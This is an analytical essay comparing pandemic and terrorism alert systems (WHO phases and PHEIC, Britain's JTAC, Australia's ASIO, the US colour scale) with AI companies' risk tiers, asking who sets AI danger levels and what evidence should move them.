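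The larger change was that the four phases in WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* "are not linked to actions to be taken at the national or subnational level". Each government should instead assess the risk in its own country, plan for several degrees of severity and scale its response to whichever one occurs. WHO described the global phase as a kind of average, so during the alert phase one country might be fighting outbreaks while another was still updating its plans.

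In 2017 WHO added a method for measuring severity that separates how easily an influenza virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much strain it puts on health services. Countries compare each of these measures with their own past influenza seasons.

These changes make it harder for a global announcement to activate a contract in a country with no outbreak. But the global phase now does little to help a health minister make any particular decision. The 2009 scale at least gave every government a common moment to act. Under the 2013 guidance, each government has to decide for itself when to act, and many lack the laboratories and staff to assess risk well.

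### An all-or-nothing alarm

The four phases apply only to influenza. For other diseases, WHO's main alarm was the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the director-general either declares or does not. The legal definition requires an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. It sets no minimum for cases, deaths or severity.

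WHO had no alert level between saying nothing and declaring a full emergency, so each declaration became a momentous decision. In *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues describe directors-general and their advisers hesitating for fear of seeming to overreact, and governments pressing WHO not to declare an emergency on their territory. WHO had by then drawn criticism for excessive caution, for declaring too late during the West African Ebola epidemic, and for not declaring at all over MERS, a respiratory disease first identified in Saudi Arabia.

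When the emergency committee met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, it split, partly because its members had little information about how severe the disease was or how easily it spread. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until 30 January to declare a PHEIC. An independent panel later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. Many governments still did little until Tedros called COVID-19 a "pandemic" in March, although Wenham and colleagues point out that the word had no legal effect.

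Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported that Tedros himself suggested in 2020 that the "binary nature" of the alarm might need review. *The COVID-19 Pandemic, the Failure of the Binary PHEIC Declaration System* (Pavone, 2022) also called for change. The most popular proposal was an intermediate level, like a traffic light's amber, for outbreaks that were not yet a PHEIC.

Wenham and colleagues opposed it. They expected outbreaks to get stuck at amber, because governments would resist the move to red even more strongly and people would come to see amber as normal. Their best example is a five-phase scale of food insecurity used in Somalia in 2011, where aid agencies got used to the middle phases and acted only when the scale reached famine. They also cite Venezuela, where the same scale couldn't be used because data were missing. They doubted that there would be enough evidence in the first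 weeks of an outbreak to tell one level from the next.

These are analogies from other fields, and the researchers concede that nobody has comprehensive data on what governments do after a PHEIC declaration. Without such data, it is hard to say that an amber level would do worse. Their more basic objection, which does not depend on the analogies, is that WHO has no power to make a government follow its advice and an extra level would not give it any.

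The committee reviewing the health regulations reached a similar view in 2021. Its members accepted that an intermediate level could help match the response to the risk and might encourage countries to report outbreaks sooner, according to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* (2021). But they doubted that another level would make countries comply, so they recommended a warning notice setting out what countries should do.

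### The pandemic emergency

In June 2024 WHO's member states added a level above the PHEIC. Under the definition in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), a "pandemic emergency" is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
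- it exceeds the capacity of health systems in those countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, fair and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

All four conditions must hold. The first resembles the old phase 6, while the second and third add the consequences that phase 6 left out. On the evidence available in June 2009, H1N1 would have easily met the first condition, but the second and third would have been disputed. The words "at high risk" allow the director-general to act before hospitals fill up. Acting that early again requires someone to forecast severity from the first few hundred cases, which was the difficulty in April 2009.

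The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 in most WHO member states. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, noted that they gave WHO no new powers. The recommendations WHO issues after a declaration are still not binding.

WHO first considered the new level publicly in May 2026, during an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus, caused the epidemic and had no approved vaccine or treatment. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), dated 17 May, Tedros declared a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Ituri province in Congo had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers from Congo, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital.

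Tedros gave detailed reasons for declaring a PHEIC but none for not declaring a pandemic emergency, the higher level. The virus had already crossed a border, and health services in Ituri were working in a war zone. An outsider cannot tell from the statement which of the four conditions the epidemic failed to meet, or how close it came. If WHO never explains such decisions, governments will struggle to predict when it might declare a pandemic emergency.

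Tedros also declared the PHEIC before an emergency committee had met, which no director-general had done before. He told reporters on 20 May that the need for action was urgent and described the pandemic emergency as the "new and highest classification". Having a higher level may have made the PHEIC a less momentous step, but Tedros did not say so, and one case is not much evidence. The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Tedros and the committee reached the same judgment in August, as WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records.

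WHO's separate risk ratings were more useful than either label to a government deciding what to do. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), dated 22 May, listed the risk as "very high" for Congo, "high" for Uganda and neighbouring countries, and "low" for the rest of the world. In 2009, by contrast, the whole world had been at phase 6. WHO also gave each group different advice in 2026. Congo and Uganda were to screen departing travellers and trace patients' contacts, their neighbours were to set up laboratories and rapid response teams, and other countries were mainly to inform travellers and be ready to detect imported cases.

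### Capability or expected harm

Like a pandemic phase, a capability threshold for AI is based on something observable and leaves out part of what people need to know about the danger. At phase 6, WHO knew that a pandemic was under way but not how severe it would be. AI developers instead fix a minimum severity in advance, such as thousands of deaths, and test whether a model could help cause harm on that scale, but they usually do not estimate how likely the harm is.

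The likelihood depends on much more than the model. As an invented example, suppose ten people a year would try to release a pathogen with a model's help, the model would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point, and each success would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll would rise by 10 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. If only one person a year would try, it would rise by 100. The model has the same ability in both cases, so it would reach the same capability threshold.

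Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed AI risk tiers that would include likelihood at the meeting that led to *Risk Tiers*, an Oxford memo. Caputo and colleagues suggest dividing expected harm into tiers, something like "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In their example matrix, the limit on likelihood falls between 85% and 95% for a minor harm and between 1% and 5% for a serious one.

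The numbers are only illustrative, but they imply a value judgement. For a single limit on expected harm to fit both ranges, the serious harm must count for between 17 and 95 times as much as the minor one. Somebody has to choose that ratio, because testing the model cannot determine it. A capability threshold involves a similar choice, which is harder to see because the threshold contains no numbers for likelihood.

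Expected-harm tiers would also let a company compare safeguards. Under what Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget, the company would estimate how much each safeguard reduces expected harm, then choose a combination that brings the model below the limit at an acceptable cost. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might work better while measurements are poor, or if regulators do not trust companies to weigh cost against risk. A very capable model may still belong in the unacceptable tier if attackers can remove its safeguards.

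The numbers are hard to get. If each of the three estimates in the pathogen example could be three times too high or three times too low, the true increase could be anywhere from about 37 to 27,000 deaths a year, a range that could cover every tier on the scale.

Caputo and colleagues admit that some AI risks cannot be quantified with present tools. They say the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. They also suspect that damage to fundamental rights, or to the public's sources of information, may never fit a numerical scale. They expect cybersecurity risks to be easier to quantify because organisations already report attacks and records of past harm allow comparison. Some cyber agencies already score incidents numerically.

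One proposal for risks that can't be quantified is to base tiers on scenarios. Experts would describe a set of representative disasters, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. Companies would use capability thresholds only if this also proved impossible. This order of preference seems right for risks where small harms come before large ones. It seems less safe for loss of control, where a company that waited for a partial disaster might not get a useful warning.

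Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, so that a model near a boundary goes into the higher tier. The buffer would be wider where measurements are less certain and where the possible harm is greater. This would cause losses like those of 2009, when governments bought vaccine they turned out not to need. Caputo and colleagues would eventually like to weigh such losses, including the forgone benefits of a model that a company holds back, but they think nobody can yet measure those benefits well enough to compare them with the risks.

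The 2009 pandemic supports adding estimates of expected harm to capability thresholds, but not replacing the thresholds. If WHO had based its alert on severity in April, it would have had to choose between death rates of 27% from Mexico and about 1% from the United States. The spread of the virus was much clearer and justified starting work on a vaccine. An AI developer could likewise require its first safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold. It could then publish an estimate of the likelihood and severity of harm, with its range of error, and revise the safeguards as the estimate improves.

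## Who sets the level

In Britain, a group of analysts sets the terrorism threat level, and in Australia the head of an intelligence agency does. In the United States, a cabinet secretary used to set it. At the AI companies, the equivalent power mostly belongs to the chief executive, who is also responsible for selling the model.

### Three ways to set a terrorism level

JTAC started work in 2003. Its staff come from more than a dozen departments and agencies, including the police, and its head answers to the director general of MI5. Ministers do not choose the level. When JTAC raised it to "severe" in August 2014, Theresa May, then home secretary, told the public that its judgements were "independent of ministers".

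Other people decide how to respond to the level. In May 2017, a day after a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, JTAC raised the level to "critical". May, by then prime minister, announced that the police had asked the defence secretary for soldiers to take over some guard duties, which would free armed officers to patrol elsewhere. Government departments have a separate three-step scale (normal, heightened and exceptional) for protecting their own buildings, so they can take account of how exposed a site is as well as how likely an attack seems.

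Because of this separation, JTAC's analysts do not have to ask whether the country can afford more guards, and ministers cannot save money by declaring the threat lower. The analysts can still be wrong, and JTAC had lowered the level a few weeks before the London bombings of July 2005. The analysts may also be inclined to rate high, because they work inside the service that people blame when an attack gets through. Outsiders can't easily judge the ratings, because most of the evidence is secret.

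Australian politicians used to set the public alert level. In September 2014 the prime minister, Tony Abbott, announced that his government had raised it on the advice of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. Since a reform in 2015, ASIO's head, the Director-General of Security, has set a single national level. In August 2024 the Director-General, Mike Burgess, raised it from "possible" to "probable" and explained the decision himself at a press conference with the prime minister. He said "probable" meant a better than even chance of an attack, or of someone planning one, within twelve months.

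Australian law bars the minister from overriding the Director-General's opinion on what advice ASIO should give. So Burgess had much of JTAC's independence, and the public also had a named person to hold to account. Few people in Britain could name the head of JTAC. But the government appoints the Director-General, and the level depends heavily on one person's judgement.

### How Washington chose a colour

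Under the American colour scale, political officials set the threat level. The fullest account of the procedure is *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors had to rely mainly on interviews because, two years after the scale began, the Department of Homeland Security still had not written down how it assessed intelligence or decided on a level.

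The process started with analysts in the department's intelligence directorate, who received reports from the CIA, the FBI and local police. They considered whether a threat was credible, whether other information supported it, how specific or imminent it was, and how bad the consequences would be. They also asked state and local officials how well protected the likely targets were, because a vulnerable target was a reason to raise the level. If the threat seemed nationwide, the directorate recommended a higher level to the secretary of homeland security.

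The secretary then consulted the Homeland Security Council, whose members included the president, the vice president, the attorney general, several cabinet secretaries, and the directors of the FBI and the CIA. If they could not agree, the president decided. In an emergency the secretary could act without consulting them, but officials told GAO that this had not happened in any of the orange alerts it reviewed. Before lowering the level, officials considered whether the dangerous period had passed and whether the extra protection had worked.

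The officials described all this as "inherently judgmental and subjective", which is probably true of any terrorism level, including JTAC's. The difference is that once the recommendation left the analysts, everyone with a say was either an elected politician or a presidential appointee. Deadlocks went to the president, who was running for re-election in the autumn of 2004.

### The dispute over politics

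Suspicion that politics influenced the alerts grew in the summer of 2004. On 1 August, three days after the Democratic Party's convention ended, Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, raised the level to orange for financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. He credited the intelligence to the president's leadership in the war on terror. Newspapers soon reported that much of the intelligence was three or four years old, and Ridge replied that his department did not "do politics". Dhiren Barot, who had scouted the buildings for al-Qaeda, pleaded guilty in London in 2006 to conspiracy to murder. The surveillance was real, but that doesn't settle why Ridge issued the alert when he did.

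Ridge made a more serious charge in his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*. On 29 October 2004, four days before the election, Osama bin Laden addressed American voters in a video. Ridge wrote that in the discussions that followed, Attorney General John Ashcroft strongly urged a higher level, with support from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, and that nobody in his own department agreed. He recalled wondering, "Is this about security or politics?" The level did not change. Ridge resigned a month later and wrote that the episode helped convince him to leave.

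The others rejected this. Frances Townsend, the president's homeland security adviser, said politics played no part in the discussion. Rumsfeld's spokesman called the story nonsense and suggested it was meant to sell books. Ridge then backed down, telling *USA Today* that he had not meant to accuse his colleagues of playing politics with security.

The remaining evidence of manipulation is fairly thin. Nobody disputes that senior officials discussed raising the level, but a message from bin Laden on the eve of an election gave them good reason to. Ridge said he suspected the motives of those who wanted to raise it, but he later softened that claim, and the level was not raised. Part of his account has earlier support. In May 2005, well before he had a book to promote, he told reporters that other officials had often been more eager than his department to raise the level, sometimes on intelligence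 he thought weak.

Ridge's side prevailed, but the procedure gave it no protection comparable to JTAC's. If Ashcroft and Rumsfeld had persisted, the question would have gone to President Bush. The public would have had no way to tell whether the decision was based on security or the election, so even an honest alert that weekend would have looked suspicious.

In *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004), the sociologist Robb Willer had tried to answer the separate question of whether an alert would have helped Bush. He compared 131 Gallup polls from February 2001 to May 2004 with 26 occasions on which the federal government had warned of an increased terrorist threat. He used time-series regression to estimate how far approval moved after a warning, taking earlier approval into account. On average, Bush's approval rose 2.75 percentage points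 after a warning. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, although a terrorism warning has no obvious bearing on that.

Bush won the popular vote in 2004 by about 2.4 points, so a politician might well want a gain in approval of that size. But approval is not the same as votes, and Willer's results on how long the gain lasted were inconclusive.

The effect of the warnings is also hard to isolate. At most five of the 26 were moves to orange, since GAO lists only five for the period. One of the five began on 17 March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, and another began eight days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. The invasion and the capture would have raised a president's ratings even without a warning. With so few warnings, a statistical model can correct for this only roughly. Even a solid effect would show only that officials had something to gain from warnings,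 not that they issued any for that reason.

### Who decides inside an AI company

The AI companies have written down their procedures in varying detail. The table compares OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | In-house experts, with comments from other staff | Not named |
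| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule or refuse | Board of directors | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is required in one case | Not stated |
| Outside review the company must obtain | None; at its own discretion | In one case, or whenever the Trust asks | None; "where appropriate" |
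| Who approves changes to the policy | Chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice | Board, after consulting the Trust | Unnamed corporate bodies |

OpenAI's decision chain looks most like the American one. Staff compile the test results, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. The group can ask for more tests or recommend against release. But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This prevents the group from effectively vetoing a launch by delaying it indefinitely.

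A committee of OpenAI's board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. That is a stronger formal check than anything in the HSAS procedure, where no one had authority over the president. But a director could find it hard to block an important release after what happened in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for reasons unrelated to any model's rating. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

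For a time, OpenAI had a partial outside check. In 2023 it described a Deployment Safety Board, joint with its main investor, Microsoft, that had to approve either company's release of a model above a certain capability. Microsoft later confirmed to the *New York Times* that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. The 2025 framework gives Microsoft no part in the decision. As a commercial partner, Microsoft was not an ideal judge because it also wanted the models released.

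It can also be hard to find out who assesses the risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a dispute over whether OpenAI's team responsible for catastrophic risks still existed. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI said it still existed.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do about its models. The officer is a staff member who runs the policy, interprets it where it is unclear and approves relevant decisions about training and release. Anthropic provides no rule for a disagreement between the two. They must promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. The Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors.

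Anthropic's board and the Trust have to approve a decision in advance only if it relies heavily on the argument that the company's own model adds little to the risk from its rivals' models. A second opinion is sensible here because the argument gets easier to make as the industry becomes more reckless. OpenAI has a similar provision, which lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. OpenAI's conditions for using it include a public admission and safeguards that stay stronger than the rival's, but not advance approval from the board.

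Anthropic is also the only one of the three that firmly requires outside review. The requirement applies when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research to the degree set out in the policy and the published version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that the second condition holds. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and need the Trust's approval. They see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. They may also finish after it, because the policy gives them 30 days but does not yet make the company wait. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to order reviews in other cases.

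In a separate yearly audit, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic also shows the full risk report to at least 200 employees. This may matter as much as the formal reviews, because 200 people who know what the company wrote are hard to mislead, and they can report violations anonymously under the policy.

Google is the hardest to assess. Its February 2025 framework gave examples of the bodies that would approve its response to a dangerous model, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council within Google DeepMind. The current version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Google states that responsibilities are clearly defined and allocated inside the company, which may be true, but a reader cannot tell whether the people who accept the risk are safety specialists, product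 managers or the chief executive. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, Google aims to share information with the government, which falls short of asking for permission.

### What governments already require

Several governments now require developers to have tiers but leave most of the choices to them. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that developers can show they meet the law by following the code, but must otherwise show it some other way. The code requires developers to cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to estimate when they will have a model beyond their highest tier,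 which gives the authorities time to prepare. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the company's own rating need not be final.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027 and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. In both states, a company that wrote a vague framework would have few specific commitments to break.

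These laws seem to have changed OpenAI's definition of serious harm more than its capability thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI produced for these laws, covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. That is a far lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the company's own Preparedness Framework. But the upper two tiers for biological and cyber risks largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical that OpenAI had already set.

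The choice of dangers did change. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The EU code counts harmful manipulation as a major risk, so the newer document has to cover it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not yet defined any tiers for manipulation. The arrangement also gave the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary a formal duty to oversee these risks in Europe, though it is not clear that a subsidiary's directors can resist the parent company. Consulting outside experts remains optional.

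China has included AI in its disaster management system. Its emergency law divides this work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. For hazards such as floods, the authorities issue public warnings in four colours, from blue to red. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee then applied the four phases to generative AI and defined four incident severity levels, according to Zhang and colleagues.

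Those four levels grade things that have already gone wrong, so they are closer to alert levels than to AI risk tiers. The scale would not cover a model that could help make a weapon but has not yet done so. China does require companies to register public-facing AI services and pass a security assessment before release, which is more than the American states require. But the assessment deals mainly with content, discrimination and reliability.

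Zhang and colleagues want regulators to fill the gap by requiring developers to test for catastrophic abilities and adopt tiers with safeguards attached. They have some reason to doubt that companies will do this voluntarily. Of the twenty companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. A possible starting point is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025 for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross, both drawn by someone other than the company selling the model.

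### Evaluators and regulators

A government could also do the testing itself. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested models from OpenAI and other companies, is AI's closest equivalent to JTAC. Both are state bodies whose specialists assess a danger and leave the response to others. But JTAC sets the threat level, whereas the institute's findings are one input to a rating that the company makes. The institute also depends on companies for access to unreleased models, while JTAC receives its intelligence from other parts of the state.

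In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions that can test models before release. It has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. Neither position commits the company to accept an evaluator's verdict over its own.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require government approval before an advanced model is released. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside the companies. The third is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

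### Knowledge, speed and interest

The best argument for letting developers set the tiers is that they know the most about their models. They can test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and they see how people use the model after release. For some dangers, almost all the evidence is inside the company. To judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, for example, Google plans to look partly at its own rate of progress, which outsiders can't measure well.

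They can also act quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on its Astra models because it had found that the models might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused many projects until they could meet the new standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had not said when its largest training run of one important type would resume. A regulator would have struggled to impose such measures because of a possibility. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force.

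OpenAI also rated its own product as dangerous despite some harm to itself, which simple self-interest does not predict. But a high rating harms a seller less than it seems to, because it advertises a powerful product. OpenAI made the decision about whether the safeguards were sufficient too, and more money depended on that decision. It announced the Critical rating on 1 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September.

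Self-interest can bias the choice of level even when no one is dishonest. The researcher Jonas Schuett, whose work Zhang and colleagues cite, points out that pausing development is so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. In the American colour scale, the suspected bias was towards raising the level, because a warning did the president little harm and might help him. An AI company is mostly under pressure to find that a model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are adequate, which makes misses more likely than false alarms.

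Anthropic, itself an AI developer, notes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. It adds that this should cover all the relevant developers, since a company that holds back alone may lose ground to less careful ones.

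Developers' knowledge of their models is a reason to have them supply the evidence, but it doesn't show that they should also judge it. British police and intelligence officers know far more about their own cases than a JTAC analyst does, and they still don't set the threat level. Speed is a better reason to leave some power with the companies. A developer could be allowed to raise a model's tier immediately, on suspicion alone, but need someone else's agreement to lower it or to declare the safeguards sufficient.

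Moving that second decision to the state would not by itself remove the conflict of interest. A president might want a domestic company's model released quickly, or a disfavoured company's model delayed. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, as was true of Ridge, so a regulator in that department would be closer to HSAS than to JTAC unless Congress protected its technical judgements from the officials above it.

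## What evidence moves a level

Terrorism analysts set threat levels using fragments of intelligence about people who are trying to hide. AI developers rely mainly on tests of a model that they own and can query as often as they like. This access gives developers much better evidence for some purposes, but both groups often have to set a level when the evidence is too limited to show either danger or safety.

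### Intention, capability and timescale

According to ProtectUK, a counter-terrorism website run by the British police, JTAC's analysts consider the available intelligence and the terrorists' intentions, capabilities and timescale. Intentions cover a group's aims and the targets it might choose. Capabilities cover the methods it could use and how large an attack it could carry out. Timescale matters because the level measures how likely an attack is in the near term, and some attacks take years to plan.

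If any one of the three is missing, an attack soon is unlikely. A group may want to bomb London but have no explosives, or have explosives but be busy with a war elsewhere. Britain's old definitions, in force in 2005, combined these factors explicitly. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Report* (2006), "substantial" meant that terrorists had the capability to attack and that an attack was within their current intent. "Critical" meant that capable terrorists were actively planning an attack within two weeks. The current definitions give only a likelihood, so analysts have to judge how the factors combine.

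Analysts rarely know all three. According to ProtectUK, the information is often fragmentary, and analysts fill the gaps by comparing the situation with earlier attacks and with events in other countries.

### London, 2005

In November 2003 JTAC raised the level to "severe general" because of a plot against the UK, which the authorities then broke up. The level stayed there through 2004 as other plots emerged. By November of that year JTAC knew of no credible current plot, but several investigations were at an early stage and it thought some of the suspects were probably planning attacks. It took the same view in February 2005.

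By May, investigators had followed up and discounted those leads. On 26 May, JTAC lowered the level to "substantial". The head of MI5 later told the committee that there had also been a belief, "it turned out wrongly", that the arrests and disruptions of 2004 had weakened the terrorists. Six weeks after the change, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's Underground and a bus.

The committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, concluded that lowering the level six weeks before the worst terrorist attack in London's history had been "not unreasonable" on the intelligence available. It even suggested that the new level, "substantial", might have been too high. By definition, "substantial" required a group with both capability and current intent, and JTAC had written that no such group existed. The analysts had gone no lower because they were seeing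 so much worrying activity, and they told readers that an attack might come without warning.

The committee also thought the change had probably not affected the chances of stopping the bombers. Security on the Underground depended on a separate level for land transport, which had not changed, and nobody had told the transport companies about the national level. The police had not materially changed their deployments either. The committee questioned the usefulness of a scale that could change with so little effect.

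The evidence that mattered was about individuals. Sengupta, Bennetto and Morris (2006), in *Calls for public inquiry into July 7*, reported that the leader of the bombers, Mohammad Sidique Khan, had come to MI5's notice at least four times, and that MI5 had decided he was not a threat. RUSI's *The Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report* adds that Khan and a second bomber had appeared on the edges of other investigations when MI5 did not know who they were. At the time, these sightings were hard to tell apart from sightings of people who never attacked anyone, though they look like clues in hindsight.

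JTAC had treated the lack of a known plot as a reason to lower the level. The strength of that reason depends on what share of plots the agencies would normally detect. Suppose analysts start with a 20% chance that somebody is planning an attack. If investigators detect 60% of plots, finding none lowers the chance to about 9%, but if they detect 20%, it falls only to about 17%.

JTAC's reports mentioned the limits of what the agencies could see, but the scale could not express them. The committee recommended a standard way of expressing these limits. Charles Clarke, then home secretary, was doubtful and told the committee that prompting action "on the basis of intelligence we do not have" was very difficult.

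JTAC raised the threat level to "critical" after the bombings. The Independent's *Level of terrorist threat is lowered* reports that JTAC lowered it one step on 21 July, hours before a second group tried and failed to carry out more attacks, and immediately reversed the change after the attempt. This was the second time in eight weeks that JTAC had lowered the level shortly before an attack.

### Christchurch and Bondi Beach

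New Zealand's threat level was "low", meaning that an attack was possible but not expected, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019. A Royal Commission of Inquiry found in 2020 that no agency had held information that should have alerted it to the attack, apart from an email the gunman sent minutes before he started shooting.

The commission also found that the agencies had focused inappropriately on Islamist terrorism, because they had not properly assessed the threat from other ideologies. The intelligence service began to build a basic picture of right-wing extremism only in 2018. In the commission's view, this imbalance did not cause the agencies to miss the gunman, who had worked alone and revealed little.

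That clears the agencies of overlooking one man, but it does little to justify the "low" rating. An agency that has barely studied a kind of extremism will have few reports about it, whether or not it is dangerous. New Zealand's detection rate for right-wing plots was probably poor, so the absence of known plots should have had little effect on the rating.

Australia's level was much higher and had been at "probable" for sixteen months when two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025. The domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, had examined one of the gunmen in 2019 because of his associates and had seen no sign of a continuing threat. ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, kept the level at "probable" after the attack.

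The national level was not wrong about Bondi, but it was a rating for a whole country over a whole year, and the organisers of a beach event could learn very little from it about that particular Sunday. As in London, the mistake was in a narrower judgement, about a man the agency had already looked at.

### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, helps show the drawbacks the agencies would have faced if they had treated every such man as a threat.

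Suppose that an attack occurs in one week out of 200, or about once every four years. Analysts have an indicator, perhaps a certain pattern of messages between suspects, that gives an alarm in 90% of the weeks with an attack and in 5% of the weeks without one. That would be a very good indicator by the standards of terrorism intelligence. Over 4,000 weeks, the results would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
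|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with an attack | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Weeks without an attack | 199 | 3,781 | 3,980 |
| Total | 217 | 3,783 | 4,000 |

The chance of an attack in a week with an alarm is 18 out of 217, or 8.3%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.005) ÷ (0.90 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) = 0.083

About 92% of the alarms are false, even though the indicator catches nine attacks in ten. Quiet weeks are so common that the 5% with false alarms easily outnumber the attacks. For half of the alarms to be true, the indicator would have to go off in only about 0.45% of quiet weeks, one-eleventh of the current rate.

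The indicator is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of an attack about seventeenfold, from 0.5% to 8.3%, and a week without an alarm lowers it to about 0.05%. If a second indicator of the same quality were independent of the first, the chance of an attack when both went off would be about 62%. But two reports may come from informants who heard the same rumour, in which case the second adds almost no information.

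### What each kind of mistake costs

Whether an 8.3% chance justifies a higher level depends on what the higher level would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Raising it makes sense when

chance of an attack > cost of raising the level ÷ harm that raising it would prevent.

If an attack would do harm worth 100 times the cost of a week of extra guards, and the guards would stop one attack in five, then in a week with an attack they would prevent harm worth 20 times their cost on average. The guards are therefore justified once the chance of an attack that week reaches 5%, so officials should act on the alarm even though it is probably false. If the guards would stop only one attack in ten, that threshold rises to 10%, and the same alarm no longer justifies them.

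Officials may be right to accept a high share of false alarms to avoid misses, as long as the response works, so a high share doesn't show that they set the threshold badly. But false alarms can also make people take the next alarm less seriously, which makes the response less effective and raises the threshold at which an alarm is justified.

In Britain, JTAC estimates only the likelihood and leaves the rest of this calculation to others. An AI developer usually has to do all of it, often without a usable estimate of the likelihood.

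### When a developer cannot rule out the danger

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as it had been able to do for earlier models, though it had not established that the model had reached it.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Before that, according to the policy's change log, Anthropic used tests specified in advance, with a sixfold buffer between the model and the danger. It dropped this approach because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

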